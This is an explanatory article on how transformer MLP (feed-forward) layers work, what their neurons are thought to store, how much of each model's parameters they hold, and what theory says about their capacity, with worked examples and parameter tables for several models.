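# The MLP layers of language models: why they hold most of the parameters and how much of their function is understood

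## What an MLP layer does and what its neurons are thought to store

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The MLP layers hold most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers understand them less well than the attention layers. The usual working hypothesis is that MLP layers store features, properties of the text that the model detects and uses, and that a feature sometimes corresponds to a single neuron.

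### Tokens, the residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Every layer then computes an update to each vector and adds it on. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One block of the model does two things to it in turn:

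$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and the vectors at earlier positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score for each possible next token. Models also rescale the vector before each layer, but the formulas here omit this step.

Only attention carries information between positions. For example, in the two-token name "Michael Jordan", the MLP layer at the "Jordan" position has no access to "Michael" unless an earlier attention layer has copied information about it to that position.

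### The formulas

The original MLP layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 transformer. The function $f$ acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the result back to the vector's original size. Training also sets the constant vectors $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$. In the 2017 transformer, $f$ was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Many later models used the GELU, a smoother curve with a similar shape. Each coordinate of the expanded vector is a neuron, and its value after $f$ is the neuron's activation.

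Recent models mostly use a gated MLP layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions, in which each neuron's value is the product of two projections of the input, only one of which usually passes through a nonlinearity. The version that caught on is SwiGLU. *MemoryLLM* (2026) presents it as the standard form in modern language models, with three matrices. In the notation used above it reads:

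$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\,\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that three matrices held as many parameters as two had before. At the end of training, SwiGLU's log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of error, so lower is better) was 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the ReLU layer. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen families all adopted the design (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Much interpretability theory still assumes the plain ReLU layer, so it may not fully apply to current models.

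### The output as a sum over neurons

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. So the plain layer splits exactly into one term per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, v_i + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The neuron's input weights $k_i$ are row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and its output weights $v_i$ are column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how well the incoming vector $x$ matches $k_i$. The better the match, the more of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream.

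This algebra underlies the view of neurons as key-value pairs, in which the key $k_i$ is the pattern that triggers the entry and $v_i$ is the value that the layer retrieves. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared the formula with that of an older design, the neural memory, and found one difference. A neural memory passes the match scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one, while the MLP layer uses $f$ and leaves them unnormalised. Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar and others with a similar observation in 2019. They then asked people what patterns the keys of a trained model respond to.

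The decomposition gives two vectors to study for each neuron, an input vector and an output vector. It is not evidence about what a layer stores, because it also holds for a layer with random weights, which stores nothing.

Attention layers also have "keys" and "values", which are easy to confuse with those of an MLP layer. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats both kinds of layer as associative memories that differ in how long their contents last. An attention layer computes new keys and values for each text, and the model discards them when it has finished. An MLP layer's keys and values are parameters that stay the same for every text, so they are a natural place to look for general knowledge.

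For a gated layer, the sum has the same form, with $a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$ (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*). But each neuron has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. The neuron can add its output vector on some inputs and subtract it on others, so the idea of one key with one meaning describes it less accurately than it describes a neuron in a ReLU layer.

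### A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan

*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses a small example to show how a neuron could hold a fact and how a model might complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Suppose the residual stream has nearly perpendicular directions for "first name Michael", "surname Jordan" and "basketball". Let a neuron's input weights be the sum of the first two directions, and its constant be −1.5. Each name contributes a signal of 1 when present.

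| Name in the text | "Michael" signal | "Jordan" signal | Sum minus 1.5 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when both names are present, so it acts as a logical AND. If its output weights are twice the "basketball" direction, it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of "basketball" to the residual stream on "Michael Jordan" and nothing on the other three names. The output weights could also include "Chicago Bulls" or "the number 23", in which case the same neuron would supply several facts at once.

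Sanderson and Sun subtract 1 instead of 1.5, which gives the same answers in the ideal case. Subtracting 1.5 leaves a margin for stray signals. If a stray signal of 0.1 came in along with "Michael Phelps", a neuron that subtracts 1 would fire slightly, while one that subtracts 1.5 would not fire.

The ReLU is essential here because without it the layer would be linear (apart from constants). A linear layer's scores for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" add up to the same total as its scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". If it gave both real basketball players a positive basketball score, it would also have to give a positive score to at least one of the invented names.

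A gated neuron can do the same job by multiplication, without a threshold. Suppose its gate projection outputs 1 for "Michael" and its other projection outputs 1 for "Jordan". When both are present, the activation is SiLU(1) × 1, or about 0.73. If either signal is zero, the activation is zero.

In 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for neurons that store facts about athletes in Pythia 2.8B, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters. One neuron per athlete seemed too wasteful to expect, so the team tested a looser hypothesis, that many neurons each respond only when the athlete's first and last names both appear, and supply all the facts about the athlete. This was false. The early MLP layers built on one another's results, and different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons.

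### Features, directions and neurons

The example assumed that "first name Michael" is a direction, which is a substantive assumption, as is the notion of a feature behind it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input, but this would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second is a property that humans understand, but a model may well use properties that nobody has thought of yet. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper uses the third, which it describes as slightly circular. This definition is also awkward for studying what neurons store, because it builds in a link between features and neurons. For most purposes, it is enough to define a feature more loosely as a property of the input that the model represents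 and uses, usually as a direction in a space of activations.

The claim that features are directions means that a representation is a weighted sum of those directions. If features with directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ are present to degrees $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is $s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + \ldots$. The degrees can depend on the text in very nonlinear ways. The Michael Jordan neuron's activation does, but the neuron still adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream.

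A space has a privileged basis when the architecture treats its coordinates specially, which makes features more likely to align with them. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If we rotate it by any rotation $R$, replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $R\,W_{\text{out}}$, and do the same for everything else that reads or writes it, the model behaves exactly as before. The expanded vector inside an MLP layer does have a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on one coordinate at a time. For example, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a neuron in an MLP layer means than what coordinate 300 of the residual stream means.

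A privileged basis encourages features to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons, with some interference between them. If the feature directions form the columns of a matrix $D$, Elhage and colleagues define the representation as superposed when $D^{\top}D$ is not invertible, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. Superposition can be useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they then seldom interfere with one another.

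Polysemanticity can be observed in a single neuron, while superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons would have polysemantic neurons but no superposition if the features' directions did not line up with individual neurons.

### The hypothesis in three parts

In these terms, the working hypothesis consists of three claims. The first is that MLP layers store features, meaning that their weights hold detectors for properties of the text and the associations that follow from them. The second is that features are directions, and the third is that some of these directions coincide with single neurons. The third claim requires the second, but not vice versa, and MLP layers could store a great deal in a form that fits neither.

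In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues analyzed small transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness of the work. They saw reasons for optimism, in principle, about understanding MLP neurons. The activation function should encourage features to line up with neurons, a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the neurons through the residual stream. In practice, they found it hard to form hypotheses about the neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They wrote that the clearest way forward would need individually interpretable neurons, and that they had found few.

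Researchers then tried both changing the model and developing theory. Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit), a new activation function, raised the share of neurons with a quickly found, clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but may have made other features harder to see. In the 2022 theoretical paper on superposition, researchers expected the first two properties they needed (that activations break down into features, and that features are directions) to be widespread, but expected features to align with neurons only sometimes.

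There are doubts about each part of the hypothesis. MLP layers probably do more than store features. The 2021 work found neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, which suggests that they erase information from the residual stream. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) accept that MLP layers hold much factual knowledge but say it is unclear how the layers store it.

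The idea that each concept is a single direction needs at least a qualification. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects findings that models represent days of the week and months of the year on loops, and years in history on smooth curves. A loop takes up at least two dimensions, so "day of the week" cannot be a single direction, though "Tuesday" perhaps can.

Opinion on the third part has gone back and forth. By early 2023, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework, was summarizing the follow-up work by saying that MLP neurons are typically uninterpretable. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that small sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on some tasks.

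### Four tests of understanding

"Understanding" a layer can mean several things, and much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which of them a study measured. Four tests are useful, and they apply to neurons and to any other unit used in their place. A convenient example is the neuron that Google DeepMind found in layer 5 of Pythia 2.8B and named the baseball neuron.

To find out what makes a neuron fire, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and describe what they share. The description is more trustworthy if it also predicts the neuron's activity on new text. Ye and colleagues automate this by having a language model summarise when the neuron fires, then use the summary to predict its firing on held-out text. When a random baseball player is compared with a random athlete from another sport, the baseball neuron is more active on the baseball player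 about 89% of the time. But on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on the "goal" in "goalkeeping", which a description based only on athletes would have missed.

A neuron's output weights give the exact vector it writes, but it is harder to tell what that vector means to the rest of the model. In the last MLP layer, multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's effect on the score of every possible next token, leaving aside the rescaling step. When the neuron is in an earlier layer, other layers read the vector first and may transform it. For example, the baseball neuron acts partly through an attention head eleven layers later, which turns its output into a higher score for "baseball" and a lower one for "football".

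To test what a neuron does, researchers ablate it, setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measure the effect on the model. Setting the baseball neuron to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, while setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The size of the effect thus depends on the method, in part because zero may be a value that the rest of the model rarely receives.

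For a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, Arora and colleagues use two versions of the test. Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as how far the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only the circuit left intact}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

and completeness is the same fraction with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second: it is enough by itself, and nothing outside it can do the job. High scores still show only that the components matter. Someone who understood them could say beforehand which outputs would change, and how.

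Explained variance is the share of the variation in an MLP layer's output that a reconstruction reproduces. Ye and colleagues computed it for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, reached 0.70. A transcoder, which imitates the layer's whole input-output function with sparsely active features, reached 0.64. Each therefore left about a third of the variation unexplained.

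The layer's own neurons score a perfect 1 only because they are the layer being reconstructed, so an exact reconstruction can explain nothing. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token lowers the score to 0.16. The score is informative only when it counts units that have also passed the other three tests, and few studies report it that way. By this standard, the baseball neuron explains little, even though much is known about it. It was one of the clearest neurons in the five MLP layers the team studied, but the team still judged that they had mostly failed to work out how those layers turn a name into a sport.

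## How many parameters the MLP layers hold, and why

A common rule of thumb is that MLP layers hold two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva and colleagues gave this as a reason to study them. The rule follows from the matrix shapes in the original transformer design. It is still a fair first guess, but the share falls to about 30% in some small models and rises to about 98% in large models that split each MLP layer into many parts.

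### The two-thirds figure

Let $d$ be the width of the residual stream. An MLP layer with $4d$ neurons has one matrix of size $4d \times d$ and another of size $d \times 4d$, which makes $8d^2$ weights. An attention layer has four matrices. Three of them compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The layer compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values, and the fourth matrix maps that average back into the residual stream. In the standard design each of the four is $d \times d$, so the layer has $4d^2$ weights, and

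$$\frac{\text{MLP weights}}{\text{MLP weights} + \text{attention weights}} = \frac{8d^2}{8d^2 + 4d^2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The number of layers cancels out. The remaining parameters in a block, such as the constants added after each multiplication, are too few to matter.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), fits the formula well. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and its MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream. The MLP layers hold 8 × 12,288² × 96 ≈ 116 billion of its about 175 billion weights, and the attention layers hold another 58 billion.

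The formula leaves out the embeddings, the table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which is a serious omission for small models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives the default GPT-2 configuration as 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 positions. This gives 56.6 million MLP weights and 28.3 million attention weights. The token embeddings add 38.6 million, and the vectors that mark positions add 0.8 million. The total matches the 124 million listed for the smallest model on NVIDIA's *GPT-2* page, and the MLP layers hold 46% of it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score possible next tokens. With two separate matrices, the MLP share would be 35%.

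Small models with large vocabularies are common today. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists configurations for Alibaba's Qwen models, from which the shares here are calculated. In Qwen 3 0.6B, the MLP layers hold 264 million of about 600 million parameters, or 44%. In Qwen 3.5 0.8B, they hold about 30%. That model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and its embedding matrix has 254 million parameters, nearly as many as all of its MLP layers together.

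Whether the total includes embeddings matters less as models grow, because the embeddings grow in proportion to $d$ while each block grows in proportion to $d^2$. Some researchers leave embeddings out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) excluded them because the error of models with different depths then followed a single trend. A quoted MLP share can therefore differ by ten percentage points or more depending on what the total includes.

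### Llama 3.1 8B in full

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is a typical recent dense model, one that uses all of its weights for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and 14,336 neurons per MLP layer. A configuration file on Hugging Face gives the exact vocabulary size, 128,256 tokens, and shows that the model uses separate matrices for looking tokens up and for scoring them.

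| Part | Matrices | Weights per layer | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 3 of 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million | 5.64 billion |
| Attention: queries and output | 2 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 million | 1.07 billion |
| Attention: keys and values | 2 of 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 million | 0.27 billion |
| Embedding and unembedding | 2 of 128,256 × 4,096 | – | 1.05 billion |
| Total | | | 8.03 billion |

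The MLP layers hold 70% of all the parameters, and 81% of those outside the embeddings. Two design choices put the second figure well above two thirds.

The MLP layers' share of the parameters depends partly on their width. Gating alone need not raise the share, because designers usually offset the third matrix it adds by using fewer neurons, as Shazeer did. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026) uses the usual widths of $4d$ neurons in plain layers and $8d/3$ in gated ones. The weight counts are then nearly equal, since $2 \times d \times 4d$ and $3 \times d \times 8d/3$ both equal $8d^2$. Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated layers and $d = 4{,}096$, is wider than this. A parameter file on Hugging Face contains a multiplier of 1.3 and an instruction to round to a multiple of 1,024. The multiplier raises the usual width from about 10,923 neurons to about 14,200, which is rounded up to 14,336.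 Each MLP layer therefore has $10.5d^2$ weights.

The other is that attention heads share keys and values. An attention layer has parallel heads, each normally with its own queries, keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so four query heads share each key and value head. This cuts the attention layer from $4d^2$ weights to $2.5d^2$. Sharing keys and values would by itself raise the MLP layer's fraction of a block's weights from 67% to 76%, and the wider MLP layer would by itself raise it to 72%, while the two together raise it to 81%.

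The 405-billion-parameter model in the same family has almost the same proportions inside each block, but its embeddings are only about 1% of the total, so its MLP layers hold 81% of its parameters.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces one MLP layer with many, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. These designs raise the MLP layers' share of the parameters to close to 100%.

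The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The first three layers have ordinary MLPs. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert that every token uses and 256 experts from which the router chooses eight for each token. Each expert is a gated MLP with 2,048 neurons, so it holds 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million weights. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, counted the whole model's weights matrix by matrix. The 257 experts in one layer hold 11.3 billion weights, about 60 times as many as the 187 million in that layer's attention. Over the whole model, the MLP layers hold 658 billion of the 671 billion parameters, or 98%.

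The MLP share of DeepSeek-V3 is smaller if we count only active parameters, the ones the model uses to process a given token. In each layer with experts, a token passes through nine of them, which together have 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 neurons, the same width as the model's three ordinary MLP layers. Each of the 61 layers therefore has 396 million active MLP weights, for a total of about 24 billion. Every token also uses all 11.4 billion attention weights. Adding the unembedding brings the active total to about 37 billion, the figure DeepSeek reports. The MLP layers hold 66% of this, similar to their share in GPT-3.

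More recent models have similar proportions. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. All but one of its 93 layers have 896 experts, and each token uses 16 of them in each of these layers. Each expert has 3,072 neurons and works on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers, half the model's width. If each expert has the usual three matrices, the experts hold 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights, or 97% of all parameters. The experts that a token uses hold about 49 billion, a little under half of the active parameters, not counting any shared experts. In the smaller Qwen 3 30B-A3B, the experts hold 95% of all parameters and just over half of the active ones.

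| Model | MLP weights | Attention weights | Embeddings | MLP share | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 56.6 million | 28.3 million | 39.4 million | 46% | 36,864 |
| GPT-3 | 116 billion | 58 billion | 0.6 billion | 66% | 4.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.05 billion | 70% | 459,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 330 billion | 72 billion | 4.2 billion | 81% | 6.7 million |
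| DeepSeek-V3, all | 658 billion | 11.4 billion | 1.9 billion | 98% | 31 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, active per token | 24 billion | 11.4 billion | 0.9 billion | 66% | 1.1 million |

The last column shows roughly how much there is to interpret. Describing every neuron would take about 37,000 descriptions for GPT-2 small, 31 million for DeepSeek-V3, and 250 million for Kimi K3.

### Why parameters are cheap to keep in MLP layers

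Part of the explanation is how cost grows with the length of the text. In the accounting of Kaplan and colleagues, each weight in a matrix costs two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. An MLP layer therefore costs the same for every token, however much text came before. The four matrices of an attention layer also have a fixed cost, but comparing a token with the $n$ tokens in its context adds roughly $2nd$ operations per layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the embeddings, this gives

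$$\text{MLP share of computation} = \frac{21d^2}{21d^2 + 5d^2 + 2nd} = \frac{21d}{26d + 2n}$$

With 1,000 tokens of context, the MLP layers do 79% of the arithmetic. Their share falls to 70% at 8,192 tokens and to 23% at 131,072, the longest context the model supports. Beyond about 33,000 tokens, the attention layers do more arithmetic than the MLP layers. The MLP layers' share of the parameters is 70% at every context length.

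MLP layers also have an advantage in memory, because they add nothing to the cache that attention needs. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in this cache to avoid recomputing them. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each of its 32 layers, which takes 128 kilobytes at two bytes per number. At the full context length the cache reaches 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's own weights. Without shared heads it would be four times as large, and Meta's report gives the size of the cache and the speed of generation as the reasons for sharing them. One copy of the MLP weights serves every user of the machine, whereas each conversation needs its own cache.

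In *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, Bian, Yu and colleagues (2025) built variants of the Llama 3.1 8B architecture with the same number of parameters but different ratios of MLP weights to attention weights. Variants with a higher ratio could produce more tokens per second, which the researchers attribute partly to fewer operations and partly to a smaller cache.

MLP layers also suit the hardware, because each one consists of two or three large matrix multiplications that a graphics processor can carry out for many tokens at once. OpenAI chose the exact dimensions of its GPT-3 models to make computation efficient and divide the work evenly between processors. This explains the models' depth and width better than their MLP share, since all eight kept the same fourfold expansion.

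Dividing an MLP layer into experts adds parameters with little extra computation per token. Because an MLP layer processes each token separately, a router can send neighbouring tokens to different experts without affecting the computation at either position. In DeepSeek-V3, a layer with 257 experts holds about 29 times as many MLP weights as an ordinary layer, but does almost the same amount of arithmetic per token. The machines still have to hold all the experts in memory, and Zhang and Su put the model's weights at 1,250 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

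### How good is the usual ratio?

Designers are willing to put many parameters in MLP layers because these parameters take little compute, but in dense models they have mostly chosen the number by convention. The 2017 transformer made the MLP's hidden layer four times as wide as its input, and *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes that most later language models adopted this ratio. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind used it in every model of its Gopher family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters.

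Early evidence suggested that the width of the MLP layers hardly matters for a model of a given size. Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters outside the embeddings fixed and varied the model's shape, including the MLP width. The loss changed by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes. Their models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI cited the result when it chose the shape of GPT-3.

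Bian and colleagues found that the usual ratio of MLP to attention parameters is probably too high if the only aim is a low loss. They trained more than 200 models, most of them with 80 to 297 million parameters. With depth and width fixed, the loss fell and then rose as they shifted parameters from attention to MLP layers. Their fitted formula gives a best ratio of 1.03 for a 1-billion-parameter model, which would put about half of each block's weights in the MLP layer. Llama 3.2 1B has a ratio of 4.8.

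They then trained a model close to the predicted optimum and compared it with one of Llama's shape, using the same 100 billion tokens of text:

| Model | MLP-to-attention ratio | Loss | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B shape | 4.8 | 2.803 | 54.9% |
| Optimised 1B | 1.07 | 2.782 | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B shape | 3.0 | 2.625 | 61.9% |
| Optimised 3B | 1.0 | 2.619 | 62.5% |

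The gain in loss is under 1% in both cases, which is consistent with the earlier finding that shape matters little. The optimised models also have a wider residual stream, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio, although the sweeps over small models do. The best ratio may rise with scale. When Bian and colleagues fitted their formula to the 1-billion-parameter models alone, it gave a ratio of 1.23 for the larger size, and the resulting model had a lower loss, 2.606. They did not train models with 7 billion parameters or establish a formula for mixtures of experts.

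Designing for speed can raise the ratio again. In a search for the fastest 1-billion-parameter model that roughly matched the loss of Llama's shape, the chosen design had a ratio of 3.6. At 3 billion parameters, the fastest design kept a ratio of 1 and reduced the cache by sharing keys and values among more heads. A high MLP share is thus one way to make a model fast, but attention layers with a smaller cache can sometimes provide the same benefit.

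It is less clear whether the low-ratio models do better because of their extra attention. In *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared two conventional models of 403 million parameters, with the output matrix frozen during training. The model with a width of 1,408 and an expansion of 1.5 did better than the one with a width of 1,024 and the usual fourfold expansion. The better model's MLP-to-attention ratio is about 1.1, close to the optimum that Bian and colleagues found, but Liao and colleagues credit the wider residual stream. In a separate check, other changes to the expansion did not consistently beat the standard shape.

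Their main experiment supports the same conclusion. They replaced each wide MLP layer with a stack of narrow ones, each with fewer neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. Each narrow layer adds its result to the stream before the next one reads it. This let them widen the stream and use fewer blocks. At 906 million parameters, they halved the number of blocks from 24 to 12, and the MLP share of block weights rose from 75% to 80%. Perplexity was almost unchanged, at 26.06 compared with 26.00, and the larger versions, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, also stayed within 1% of the conventional models' perplexity. Evidently, MLP layers can hold anywhere from half to four fifths of a good model's block weights, at least at these sizes.

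The same experiments suggest that the hidden layer may not need to be wide. In models of 113 million parameters, Liao and colleagues kept the attention layers and the number of MLP weights (85 million) the same. A stack of eight layers with 384 neurons each reached a loss of 3.742, slightly lower than the 3.766 of a single layer with the same total of 3,072 neurons. Earlier studies had found narrow layers worse, so the result may depend on how the layers are stacked.

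The best MLP width also seems to depend on the task. *Scale Efficiently* (2021) found that a model with one change to the MLP width clearly beat the standard model after fine-tuning, but not on the pretraining objective. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) tested how well one-layer models memorise data. Performance dropped sharply when the MLP layer had fewer neurons than the residual stream had dimensions, and improved only marginally when it had more. This threshold is a quarter of the conventional width, but a one-layer model on an artificial task is weak evidence about what a large language model needs.

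For mixtures of experts, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, asked how to divide computation, rather than parameters, between experts and attention. They note that designers usually inherit this split from dense models or tune it by rules of thumb. In their experiments the best ratio of expert computation to attention computation rose with the training budget $C$ according to

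$$r^* = \alpha\, C^{\beta}, \qquad \alpha = 6.7 \times 10^{-5}\,(1-S)^{-1.23}, \qquad \beta = 0.24\,(1-S)^{0.21}$$

where $1-S$ is the fraction of experts that each token uses. If a token uses one expert in 32, as with the routed experts in DeepSeek-V3, then $\beta$ is about 0.12, and ten times as much training computation raises the best ratio by about 30%. This supports giving a growing share of the work to MLP layers as models scale up. But the one model whose size the paper gives in detail has only 550 million parameters, so applying the formula to a model a thousand times larger is a long extrapolation.

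### Share of parameters and importance

The MLP layers' share of the parameters does not measure their importance. The attention layers of DeepSeek-V3 hold under 2% of its weights, but without them no information could pass between tokens. The parameter count also doesn't measure how much each MLP weight contributes.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that widening an MLP layer mainly adds directions that its internal activations use weakly. The study varied the MLP width in Llama-style models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and estimated how many directions the activations used. One measure, which gives weight even to directions with little variation, grew almost in proportion to the width. Another, which mostly reflects the directions with the most variation, grew roughly as the width to the power 0.4 to 0.6, so doubling the width raised it by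 only about a third to a half. The second trend was noisy.

Those weak directions may still be useful. A feature that is absent from most texts contributes little to the overall variation, even if the model depends on it when it appears. If MLP layers store many rare facts, much of their capacity should look weak by this measure.

Models with the same share of parameters in their MLP layers can also perform differently depending on which layers hold those parameters. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) kept the total number of MLP parameters fixed but concentrated them in some of the layers. Using very few layers hurt performance, but in two of the configurations, with 285 and 570 million parameters, most of the moderately concentrated models beat the model with evenly spread MLP parameters on every task.

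## Theory: how many facts and features a layer can hold

In theory, a vector can represent far more features than it has dimensions if few are present at the same time. A layer needs more capacity to compute new features from old ones than to represent them. The number of features it can compute and the number of facts it can store both grow roughly in proportion to its parameters. It is less certain whether features line up with single neurons, since theory offers one reason why they would and several why they might not.

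### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but for many more that are nearly so. Take two random directions, each a vector of length 1. Their dot product is the sum of $d$ small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream, this is about 0.009. The chance that the dot product is larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon$, in either direction, is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, all of them are likely to stay within the tolerance as long as $N$ is well below

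$$N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For $d = 12{,}288$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 20 trillion directions, any two of them within six degrees of perpendicular. The number grows exponentially, but slowly at first. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the same tolerance gives only 7 random directions, fewer than the 768 perpendicular ones available. A tolerance of 0.2 gives about 2,200.

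The small overlaps matter when a later layer reads a feature. Suppose $k$ other features are present, each with strength 1, so that the activation vector $x$ includes the sum of their directions. Taking the dot product with the direction $d_i$ gives

$$d_i \cdot x = s_i + \sum_{j \text{ present},\, j \neq i} d_i \cdot d_j$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Each term in the sum has variance $1/d$, and the variances add up, so the noise has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 50 active features in 12,288 dimensions, this is 0.064. A threshold of 0.5 then separates present from absent features very reliably, because the noise would have to reach almost eight standard deviations to cause a mistake. The Michael Jordan neuron reads two directions at once, which raises the noise to about 0.09, still far below its margin of 0.5.

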